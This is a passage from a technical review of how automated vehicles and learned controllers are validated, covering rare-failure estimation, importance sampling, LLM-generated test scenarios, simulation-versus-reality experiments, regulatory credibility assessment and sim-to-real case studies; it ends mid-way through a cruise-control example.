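Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the same reasoning to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter scenarios levels off. They leave the case where the season and the software both change to future work, although retrained cars often face it.

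### Estimating the chance of something new

These bounds concern how often a car fails, and leave open whether its failures come from familiar situations or new ones. The Good-Turing estimate addresses novelty directly. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If observers have recorded n observations and sorted them into types, the estimated chance that the next observation belongs to a type never seen before is

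number of types seen exactly once / n.

If a test team records 20,000 encounters with other road users and sorts them into 400 types, 60 of which occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 60/20,000, or 0.3 per cent (about one in 333). The reasoning treats each recorded encounter as if it had come last. It would then have been new to the team only if its type appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 60 of the 20,000.

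The team can apply the same reasoning to hazards. If the car behaved hazardously in 4 of the 60 encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter is both new and hazardous is 4/20,000, or one in 5,000. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases.

The estimate uses only counts, so it predicts how often surprises will occur but not how serious they will be. A plastic bag and a driver coming the wrong way up a slip road each add one to the total. Like any count of scenarios, the estimate also depends on how finely the team divides them. If the team sorts encounters into "car", "pedestrian" and "other", it will probably find no category that occurred only once and conclude that no surprises remain.

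The estimate is most useful for detecting a heavy tail, in which a great many different hazards are each very rare but together are common enough to matter. Compare two invented cars, each of which behaves hazardously once in 10,000 encounters:

| | Few hazards | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance of each, per encounter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Hazardous events in 300,000 encounters | About 30 | About 30 |
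| Types seen exactly once | 1 or 2 | About 30 |
| Reduction in hazard rate if engineers fix every type seen | About 95% | About 0.3% |

After 300,000 encounters, both cars have the same record and would get the same bound on their failure rate, but they differ in the number of hazard types seen only once. Fixing hazards one at a time hardly helps the car with the heavy tail of rare hazards. Its engineers need a general remedy, such as having the car drive more slowly whenever the software is unsure what it sees.

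Severity can have a heavy tail as well. Suppose that 999 surprises in 1,000 cause one unit of damage and the remaining one causes 10,000. The average is about 11 units per surprise. But a team that has studied 100 surprises has a 90 per cent chance of having missed the severe kind, in which case it would estimate the average at 1 unit.

### Breaking the risk down by situation

A single failure rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 99 of 99,000 people in clear weather and 50 of 1,000 in heavy rain. The pooled rate is 0.15 per cent, while the rate in rain is 5 per cent. If the detector is then used in a city where a fifth of encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain, the overall rate rises to about 1.1 per cent, roughly seven times the original pooled rate.

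Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to estimate a component's risk of failure and show separately where data are scarce. Engineers divide the operational design domain (ODD) into situations such as "rain, low wind, night", estimate the failure probability in each, and combine the results into an overall risk, weighted by how often each situation occurs. They also calculate an uncertainty for each situation, W / (r + W), where r is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a pass-or-fail outcome. Eight observations leave an uncertainty of 0.2, while 998 reduce it to 0.002.

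Herd and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that detects pedestrians and other objects in road images. They found local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single pooled rate did not show. They want firms to collect further evidence in "shadow mode", in which the network processes real traffic without controlling the car.

This is one of the more practical attempts to quantify SOTIF risk, because engineers can use it to decide where to test next. However, it covers one component at a time, and its situations reflect only the conditions someone has listed. If the detector fails on people carrying umbrellas and nobody has listed umbrellas, those failures are averaged in with the other results for rain.

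### Making rare events common

If crashes are too rare to count, testers can arrange for dangerous situations to happen more often and correct for this afterwards. The technique is called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate from n tests is

(1/n) × Σ crash(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where crash(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/q reduces the weight of crashes that the testers made artificially common.

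Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those encounters and in no others. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 encounters. In a simulation where half of all encounters are sharp cut-ins, 1,000 tests should produce 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, testers give each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which equals the true rate of one in 100,000. In natural traffic, the testers would need five million encounters to see 50 crashes.

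The correction works only if q(x) is above zero for every situation in which the car might crash. If a mattress falls off a vehicle ahead once in 100,000 encounters, and the car always hits it, the true crash rate doubles from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. If the simulation contains no mattresses, the estimate stays at one in 100,000 however many tests the team runs, and more tests make the team more confident in the wrong number.

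*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to continuous traffic. In the simulation, the surrounding cars mostly drive as people did in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. Training rewards the network for making the resulting estimate of the crash rate less variable.

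Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because nearly all driving is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning discards the moments that could not soon lead to a crash, joins up the rest and trains the network on what remains. In a preliminary experiment, a network was trained only to cause crashes. This method removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps and the network learned the task, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

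Feng and colleagues counted how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent. They ran simulations and then tested a real Lincoln MKZ, driven by the open-source system Autoware, on two test tracks. On the tracks, the car reacted to simulated traffic, as in the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests that car makers use.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in accelerated traffic | Speed-up |
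|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 |

The evidence for the simulated motorway is strong. The team ran 234 million tests in simulated natural traffic, and the weighted results of the accelerated tests matched them in crash rate, crash type and impact speed. The same simulated traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model without further training. For the real car, nobody could check the result by driving 25 million natural tests. With only 156 tests, a rare kind of crash that should have received a large weight might easily not have occurred.

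The team encountered a related problem in simulation. They trained one version of the network on data collected with the policy it was still learning. That version produced more and more crashes, yet the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. The team solved this by collecting the data with a fixed policy instead.

Designers of accelerated tests also need to know in advance which moments are dangerous, and they usually judge this with a simplified model of the car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a method that learns, during testing, where this model and the real car differ in safety. These differences matter especially for a learned policy, which may fail in situations that a conventional driving model handles easily.

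### Searching for failures

Engineers who want to repair a car may care less about its crash rate than about examples of crashes. In adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, a reinforcement-learning agent controls disturbances such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The agent receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for improbable disturbances, so it searches for the most likely way for the car to fail. For example, a crash that requires a pedestrian to sprint backwards scores lower than one that requires the pedestrian to hesitate slightly at the kerb.

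Language models can now propose test scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tested a simulated robot that had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order while avoiding obstacles. It had trained on 15 million random layouts. On a laptop, one language model proposed new layouts from a description of the robot, the room and the safety requirements. A different model criticised the layouts, and the first revised them.

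The robot then attempted each layout 50 times. If it succeeded in 45 attempts or fewer, hit obstacles more than 24 times in total, or reached fewer than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the program had the model generate similar layouts. Otherwise, the program had the model generate something new and gave it short descriptions of recent layouts to avoid repetition.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts from language models with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed about 80 per cent of its attempts in the random layouts. In the language models' layouts, it completed fewer and collided more often. In one of the worst layouts, with obstacles crowded around the starting point, it collided 144 times in 50 attempts. In a revised version with fewer obstacles near the start, it collided 89 times but ran out of time in 15 attempts instead of 2.

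The researchers then grouped the bad layouts by their written descriptions and identified "dense clusters of obstacles" near the start as a triggering condition. In the SOTIF standard's terms, this moved the scenarios from unknown to known. Engineers can now retrain the robot on such layouts or add a safeguard.

This is a useful way to find faults and takes few resources, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage over random layouts. The language models' layouts usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random layouts had 1 to 20 tiles and, on average, fewer obstacles. More tiles and obstacles give the robot more chances to fail. A comparison with random layouts that also had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would show how much the models' designs contributed.

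The written descriptions also don't reliably explain why the robot fails. The description of the layout with the third-lowest reward emphasised "reduced obstacle density near the center", yet the robot went to a wrong tile in 10 of its 50 attempts. The layout with the highest reward blocked the most direct routes, according to its description, but the robot completed it every time without a collision. Engineers would need to vary one feature at a time to establish what triggers a failure.

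These results also don't give a failure rate. Estimating one by importance sampling requires the probability of each scenario both in the test and in real use, and nobody knows either for a layout that a language model generated. The language models also covered the room less evenly than random placement did, favouring patterns such as circles, T-junctions and arcs. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend random layouts for coverage and language models for difficult cases.

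### What a search cannot find

A search can find failures only in scenarios that its generator can express. The robot's scenario format contains the positions and sizes of fixed obstacles and the positions and numbers of tiles. It cannot describe a wet floor or a person walking across the room, so the language model cannot generate a test with either. Feng and colleagues varied the behaviour of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or the road signs. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that many search methods vary only a few hand-picked quantities, and that rare-event simulations often use simplified models of traffic. Its own method searches the paths of all the road users directly, which allows more complicated interactions but adds no new kinds of object.

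Engineers can widen the format whenever a real drive turns up something that it lacks, so accelerated testing still depends on road testing.

The other limit is the test oracle, the means of deciding whether the system failed. Failures other than crashes can be hard to recognise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either accepts the car's planned move or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their model of the other drivers. Salako and Muhammad also show that logs which record failures without distinguishing missed dangers from needless interventions can lead to dangerously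 optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

For a controller with an inferred objective, the oracle (the test for what counts as a failure) is the harder of the two limits. If the cruise control with the 1.1-second gap never crashes, a search for crashes will find nothing wrong with it, however much the search is accelerated. A search for low scores on the estimated reward would not expose errors in the estimate either.

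People could act as the oracle by watching drives and objecting to bad ones. The failure-free formula still applies, so if reviewers watch 300 randomly chosen drives and object to none, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that people would object to fewer than 1 in 100. For the testers to claim fewer than one in a million, reviewers would have to watch three million drives and object to none. At one minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, and they would have to start again whenever the firm retrained the policy.

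## Experiments that compare simulation, rigs and vehicles

Accelerated testing reduces the road driving needed only if a car's result in the simulator, pass or fail, matches the result it would have on the road. Researchers can check this by running the same scenario at several test stages and comparing the results. A failure that occurs only in the test is a false alarm and wastes engineers' time, but a pass that the real car would not repeat is more dangerous because it creates false confidence. Both errors result from the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in a test and in real use.

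### One small car and four kinds of test

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares four kinds of test using a small robot car on indoor tracks. The car carried a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres, and infrared cameras in the room tracked its position 100 times a second.

The team tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. It learned by imitating 50 recorded laps, which gave nearly 180,000 training images. The modular system has no learned parts. It groups the depth sensor's readings into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it.

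The four kinds of test were SIL, VIL, mixed reality, and runs with the real car and real obstacles. In VIL, the driving system received only simulated sensor data, while in mixed reality only the obstacles were simulated.

The easy layout had two obstacles on straight sections, where the car had plenty of time to react. The hard layout had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third layout was in a different room, with a cluttered background, narrower lane markings and no centre line. A run failed if the car left the road or hit an obstacle, so it was always clear whether a run had failed. The table shows how many runs failed.

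| System and layout | SIL | VIL | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

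The test results all agreed on the easy layout, but on the hard layout the same simulator underestimated one system and overestimated the other. In simulation, the end-to-end system left the road in every run, although the real car never did. The modular system completed every simulated run but failed half the time on the real car.

In the new room, the simulator went from too harsh to too lenient on the end-to-end system. The real car failed every run, after 37 per cent of the track on average, while the simulated car passed every time. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the change of scenery confused the network, and that the simulation missed this because its visuals were fixed. Engineers therefore could not have corrected the SIL results by assuming that the simulator was always too harsh on this network.

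### Which part of the simulation was wrong

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) had already compared lane-keeping systems in simulation and on a small car. Such studies mainly established that there is a gap between the two. The 2025 experiment also included an ablation, in which one part of a system is removed to see what changes, to look for the cause of the gap.

The team bypassed the modular system's obstacle detection and gave its planner the obstacles' exact positions. They then repeated the hard layout eight times in SIL and eight times with the real car, and none of the 16 runs failed. The distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The real car's earlier failures had therefore come from detecting obstacles too late, and they did not appear in SIL because its simulated sensor data was unrealistically clean.

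The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, but this mattered less. When the team sent both cars identical throttle commands, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car went 0.87 metres further. The simulated car's left turns had a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Its right turns were off by only 0.16 metres, possibly because someone had calibrated the simulation on right turns. Despite these errors, the simulated car, like the real one, completed the hard layout whenever the planner knew where the obstacles were. A large error in simulated motion can therefore leave the test result unchanged if the controller can correct for it.

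The ablation was impossible for the end-to-end system because it has no separate stage at which to insert the correct positions, so the evidence about the cause is less direct. VIL replaced the simulated car's motion with real motion but kept the simulated images, and the system still failed all five runs on the hard layout. Mixed reality replaced most of the simulated image with a real one, and the failures disappeared. Together, these results also suggest that the problem was in perception.

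Fidelity, or how closely a test reproduces the sensing, motion and surroundings of real use, therefore has several dimensions. VIL reproduces motion more faithfully than SIL but is no better in sensing, so it helps only if the controller's difficulty is with motion. Even where VIL came closer to the real failure count, with 2 failures of the modular system in 8 runs, the car hit a different obstacle and left the road in a different place than in the real tests, so those runs would have misled an engineer deciding what to repair.

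The experiment's most promising result is that mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row of the table. The exact match for the modular system on the hard layout was partly luck, though. If the true failure rate was one half in both kinds of test, two sets of eight runs would have the same number of failures only about one time in five. The simulated obstacles were also less well aligned with reality when they were far away or near the edge of the image. Mixed reality saves engineers from placing real obstacles, but its background comes from a real camera, so they must still take the car to the places where it will drive, as the team had to do before it could reproduce the failure in the new room.

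The samples are small. Even if SIL and the real car had the same failure rate for the modular system on the hard layout, all four failures would occur in the real runs about 4 per cent of the time. The 5-to-0 difference for the end-to-end system is more convincing, but repeating one layout does not show how often simulation results are misleading across many layouts. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that their simulator was not fully photorealistic and that their car was too small to reproduce all the physics of a full-size one. They expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, but to a different degree. The experiment shows that better motion alone may not correct a wrong verdict, but its percentages do not apply to production cars.

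### Why similar images are not enough

Few other studies report how often the verdicts differ, which is the result a car maker most needs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, and 96 compared driving behaviour, such as speed or path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes, mostly collisions, and 8 reported pass/fail results or how often the automated system disengaged.

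A study can therefore succeed by its own measure without showing that tests have become more trustworthy. If a team makes simulated camera images look much more like real ones, but the detector already found every pedestrian in the old images, the test verdicts will stay the same. A timing error of a few hundredths of a second, however, could change the verdict for a car that stops just short of a pedestrian. The survey recommends changing one discrepancy at a time and following its effects through the car's behaviour to the verdict.

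They also want researchers to publish paired results. For each scenario, researchers would record whether the system passed in simulation and whether it passed in reality, then count the four combinations. They would report borderline scenarios separately from routine ones, because two tests can easily agree when the car is nowhere near failing. The small-car experiment is a step in this direction, but its three layouts are too few to estimate how often each combination occurs.

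The survey covers peer-reviewed work published since 2018 and excludes industrial reports, so it may miss better paired data held by car makers. Of the 235 published studies, 188 report no publicly available code, data or other material, so outsiders would have trouble combining their results.

### When two simulators disagree

Comparing simulators with each other is much cheaper than comparing them with reality, so researchers can do it for hundreds of scenarios. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired fast, simple simulators with slower, more detailed ones. The simple simulators supply the exact positions of other road users and use a basic model of the car's motion. The detailed ones use more realistic physics and, in one of the two pairs, also simulate the laser sensor the car uses to detect obstacles.

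The team tested two driving systems that also run on full-size research cars. Autoware Mini had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and respond to a car cutting in, while FrenetiX had to change lanes on a busy motorway. The tests covered 592 scenarios in total. The simple and detailed simulators led to the same verdict in 78.5 per cent of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3 per cent of the FrenetiX ones.

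In most of the scenarios where the simulators agreed, both reported a pass. Both reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios, or about ten. Two simulators that each failed 13 per cent of scenarios independently and at random would agree on about 77 per cent and both report a failure in 1.7 per cent. An agreement rate of 78.5 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the simple simulator can predict the detailed one's result.

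Some disagreements may also be trivial. For FrenetiX, coming within 0.5 metres of another vehicle counts as a failure. A car that passes at 0.45 metres in one simulator and 0.55 metres in the other behaves almost identically in both, but fails only in the first. In the agreement rate, this counts the same as a crash in one simulator and a safe pass in the other.

Sorokin and colleagues used the paired results to train a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators will agree. Their tool, SimFusion, searches for failures and sends a scenario to the simple simulator only if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence. When the FrenetiX classifier predicted agreement, it was right 74 per cent of the time, a modest improvement on the 62.3 per cent that would have come from always predicting agreement.

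Within the same time limits, the tool found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. A failure counted only if it occurred in the detailed simulator. The importance of this check was clearest in the cut-in scenario, where six searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches with the detailed simulator found 129 on average, in about half as many tests.

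The researchers' own comparison only partly supports their claim that the improvement comes from the classifier and not merely from having two simulators. The tool found 17 to 22 per cent more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random. By that measure, random choice would also have produced much of the gain over using the detailed simulator alone.

As an audit, the team took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario, 20 per cent of these tests failed, and for FrenetiX 16 per cent did. The paper does not give the sample size, so these figures are uncertain, but even a much lower rate would rule out using such passes as evidence that a car is safe to release. Engineers can accept missed failures in a search, because the search still finds useful failures to repair.

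None of the 592 comparisons involved a physical car, so the audit counts only the failures that the detailed simulator would have caught. It would miss any failure caused by a mistake that both simulators share, such as overestimating the grip of a wet road.

### Combining a few real tests with many simulated ones

Engineers can use an imperfect simulator without assuming its results are correct, if they also have some real tests to compare them with. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a control variate, a standard statistical method that uses an easily collected measurement to correct for chance variation in one that is harder to collect.

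Suppose that a firm wants to know how close its car comes to other vehicles, on average, when crossing junctions. It makes 100 real drives, and the average closest distance is 12 metres. It also simulates those 100 drives and gets an average of 11 metres. It then simulates 900 other drives from the same kinds of junction and gets 10 metres. The real drives apparently happened to involve easier traffic than usual, so the firm should lower its estimate of 12 metres. The corrected estimate is

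average of real runs + β × (average of extra simulated runs − average of paired simulated runs).

The number β determines how much of the simulated difference to apply. It depends on r, the correlation between the real and simulated scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. If r is 0.9 and the real and simulated distances vary by similar amounts, the best β is 0.81. The estimate is then 12 + 0.81 × (10 − 11), or about 11.2 metres. The simulator's distances are consistently a metre too short on the paired drives, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the method uses only differences between simulated averages.

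With n paired runs and k extra simulated runs, the method multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − r² × k/(n + k).

In the example, this factor is 1 − 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.271, so the 100 real drives are as informative as 100/0.271, or about 369, real drives without simulation. Even with unlimited simulated drives, the factor cannot fall below 1 − r² = 0.19, so the 100 real drives can be at most as informative as about 526 without simulation.

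Luo and colleagues tried the method on real driving data, using a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. With 138 paired runs at junctions and 781 extra simulated ones, the variance of the estimated closest distance fell by 82.9 per cent. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real runs. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995. However, the simulator had an advantage because it started from recordings of the same drives it had to reproduce, with the same driving policy in control. A new policy that drives differently might not give such a high correlation.

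The method barely helped with a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. The simulated and real errors correlated at only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by about 0.3 per cent. The team then used some of the paired runs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6 per cent overall, partly because runs used for training could not also contribute to the estimate.

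This is a sound way to measure average performance, and it does not require the simulator to be accurate. It is much less useful for rare failures. Suppose one drive in 1,000 ends in a crash, both in reality and in simulation, but the simulator reproduces only half of the real crashes and produces an equal number that would not happen in reality. Simulation and reality then agree on 99.9 per cent of drives, but the correlation is only about 0.5, and even unlimited simulation would reduce the variance by only a quarter.

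A sample of 100 real drives would probably contain no crashes. With no variation in the real results, the calculated correlation with the simulator is zero or undefined, and the firm has no basis for choosing β. If it sets β to zero, the estimated crash rate is also zero, and the usual formula gives that estimate zero variance, so the firm would seem to have proved that its car never crashes. The bounds for failure-free driving still apply, and they require a great deal of real driving.

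Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and does not capture the risk of extreme events. It also assumes that the real and simulated runs are fair samples of the conditions the car will face. Test teams often deliberately collect interesting or dangerous scenes, so they would have to correct for that separately.

### When a simulated result may count

A firm has to decide which tests it can run only in simulation. Steimle and colleagues propose deciding this separately for each test case. Engineers assign each model on a test bench a validity domain, the range of conditions in which it is accurate enough for the purpose. They discard the benches that cannot run the controller, and then the models whose validity domains are too narrow for the test. They combine the remaining models, check that connecting them does not introduce errors or delays, and choose the cheapest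 valid combination.

They then run the test and check whether the choice was justified. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes, and the engineers expect the automated car to brake too. They choose a simple model of the car's motion, which in the paper's example is valid for sideways accelerations of up to 3 m/s². But the car changes lanes abruptly, with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². The model is not valid at that acceleration, so the result does not count, whether pass or fail. The engineers repeat the test with a more complex model, valid up to 8 m/s² in the example.

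The check after the run is the most valuable step for a learned controller, because it is hard for engineers to predict what the car will do. They could always use the most detailed model instead, but they would lose much of the speed that makes simulation attractive.

The procedure's weakness is that it requires knowing the validity domains. Steimle and colleagues found accepted ways of measuring these domains for only some kinds of model, including some models of vehicle motion, and generally not for sensor models. An automatic version of the procedure, strictly applied, would have to reject every model without an objectively established domain, so for now experts have to judge. The lack of accepted methods for sensor models is a problem because the small-car experiment suggests that sensing can matter more than motion.

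Regulators have accepted simulation most readily where the models are well understood. One example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding. Under UN Regulation No. 140, a manufacturer that has physically tested one version of a car may use simulation to show that other versions comply, provided it has first validated the simulator against physical tests. The manoeuvres are fixed, and the result depends mainly on the car's motion, which engineers can measure precisely. None of this is true when testing whether a car can recognise pedestrians in the rain.

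For automated driving, regulators ask for a credibility assessment, a documented argument that a simulation is good enough for the claim it supports. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lists five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the intended assessment. A simulator can match real measurements well and still fail, for example if it does not model the weather in which the car will operate.

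According to the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the United Nations' guidelines on testing automated driving similarly recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator in scenarios the comparison did not cover. The UN's new rules on automated driving require credible test environments.

Euro NCAP, the organisation that publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, also accepts some virtual tests if the manufacturer validates its model and physical tests confirm the results. Its protocol allows idealised perception, in which the simulated car receives perfect information about its surroundings. This is reasonable for checking how a car brakes or steers once it has detected a hazard, but it can miss failures caused by perception. In the ablation on the small car, giving the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles reduced its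 failure rate from one half to zero. A good result with idealised perception therefore needs separate evidence that the car detects hazards in time.

The survey also recommends that assessors decide how large a discrepancy between simulation and reality each claim can tolerate. If simulated stopping distances are usually within 20 centimetres of the real ones, a pass is probably reliable when the simulated car stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian, but when it stops 10 centimetres short, the verdict should remain open until the car has been tested physically. This would be a practical way to choose which simulated tests to repeat on a track, but it requires a pass mark, which an inferred objective does not supply.

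Credibility depends on the controller as well as the simulator. On the hard layout, the same simulator produced false alarms for one driving system and false confidence for the other. The survey warns that retraining a driving system can change which discrepancies matter, even if the simulator stays the same. It recommends identifying and repeating the earlier comparisons that a change affects, instead of keeping or discarding all the old evidence. Engineers will find this easier for a modular system, where they can often see which part has changed. After retraining an end-to-end network, they may have to repeat a sample of the paired tests to check whether the simulator still predicts what the real car does.

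## Learned controllers taken from simulation to hardware and road

The experiments that compare test stages keep the controller the same and change the test. In a development project, engineers also change the controller to fix problems the previous stage exposed. Case studies record these fixes, but few case studies exist. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) briefly reviews field experiments with reinforcement learning on automated vehicles and describes only four, two of them from the same project. The team that built a controller is usually the one that reports on it, and it has less reason to publish if the controller failed on the rig. Case studies can therefore identify problems that arise between stages, but they can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

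### An exhaust controller whose reward did not transfer

A diesel engine can send some of its exhaust back into the cylinders. This lowers the combustion temperature, which reduces nitrogen oxides, but it also leaves less oxygen, which produces more soot. A valve controls how much exhaust returns. In *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop*, Picerno, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to control this valve on a 2-litre engine. Five times a second, the network reads 13 signals, such as engine speed and pedal position, and sets how fast the valve opens or closes.

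The team wrote the reward by hand. It subtracts points for nitrogen oxides, soot, too little pressure from the turbocharger, unsafe valve commands and software failures, each with its own weight, which the team found by trial and error. The pressure term stands in for torque because no other indicator of torque was available both in simulation and on the rig.

A hand-written safety limit outside the network caps the valve opening as the car pulls away, when too much recirculated exhaust can stall the engine. The reward also penalises the network when its output exceeds that limit.

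Training began in model-in-the-loop (MIL) simulation, which ran 7.5 times as fast as real time. The network trained on random five-minute stretches of a standard emissions-test driving cycle. The best policy cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 7.7 per cent and soot by 26 per cent compared with a model of the conventional controller.

The team then moved a policy from this training to a HIL rig with a production control unit and a real turbocharger, throttle valves and injectors. Before any retraining, the simulated engine emitted 23 per cent less nitrogen oxides under this policy than under the production controller, but 30 per cent more soot. Although the engine model was the same as before, the real parts responded late and imperfectly, and the production software differed from the simplified version in MIL.

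More training on the rig raised the reward slightly but did not restore the balance between the pollutants. The team therefore ran five training runs with different weights for nitrogen oxides and chose the best, which brought both pollutants below the production controller's level. That run used a heavier penalty on nitrogen oxides, which is odd because the transferred policy's problem had been soot. Picerno and colleagues do not explain this, but further training with the old weights may have cut soot too far at the expense of nitrogen oxides.

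The team had tuned the reward weights to the simulator. With real parts in the loop, the same weights produced a different trade-off between soot and nitrogen oxides, so the objective needed retesting at this stage. The problem could not be seen from the reward, which rose while the balance stayed wrong. The engineers noticed it because they also compared each pollutant separately with the production controller.

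With the new weights, they trained five policies on the rig, four that had already trained in simulation for different amounts of time and one that had not.

| Training cycles in simulation | Rig time to best reward | Nitrogen oxides | Soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 hours | −1.2% | −0.1% |
| 25 | 205 hours | −2.2% | −1.5% |
| 120 | 156 hours | −2.5% | −5.9% |
| 150 | 32 hours | −0.1% | −5.8% |
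| 180 | 134 hours | −1.0% | −9.0% |

In the best of four results, pre-training cut the rig time from 189 hours to 32, or 72 including the 40 hours of simulation. The four results averaged 132 hours on the rig. The policy with the least pre-training took longer than the one with none. Each starting point was run only once, so some of these differences are probably luck.

The improvement over the conventional controller was also much smaller on the rig than in MIL. The rig figures have limits too, because the simulated engine calculated the emissions and the team tested the policies on the same driving cycle used to train them. The study had no vehicle stage, so the team did not measure real exhaust emissions.

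### Cruise control that smooths traffic

On a busy motorway, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards through the traffic. CIRCLES, a consortium of American universities working with car makers, set out to damp these waves and save fuel with modified cruise controls. An automated car that brakes and accelerates more gently than the car ahead gives the drivers behind it a steadier car to follow.

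Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024), in *From Sim to Real*, describe an early version that the consortium tested on four Toyotas. They recorded 772 kilometres of driving on Interstate 24 near Nashville and replayed it in a one-lane simulation, with the learned controller following the recorded car. The controller observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap. Its hand-written reward at each step is

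1 − fuel use − 0.002 × acceleration² − 2 × P,

where P is 1 if the gap is under 7 metres, over 120 metres or shorter than one second of travel, and 0 otherwise. Without the last term, the best way to save fuel would be to stop. In simulation, the policy cut fuel use by 16 per cent for the automated car and by 10 per cent on average for the group of cars that included those behind it.

The simulation had no lane changes, but on the road the gap can suddenly become very large when the car ahead changes lanes. The radar also reports a gap of 250 metres whenever it stops detecting the car ahead, for example on a sharp bend. During training, the network had learned to stay within 120 metres, so it stopped encountering larger gaps and gradually lost the ability to handle them. At high speed and with a gap of more than 150 metres, it slowly braked instead of catching up.

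The engineers corrected this by hand, without retraining the network. They blended its output with a fixed, gentle acceleration:

acceleration = (1 − c) × network's choice + c × 0.75 m/s²,

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap − 120)/10)).

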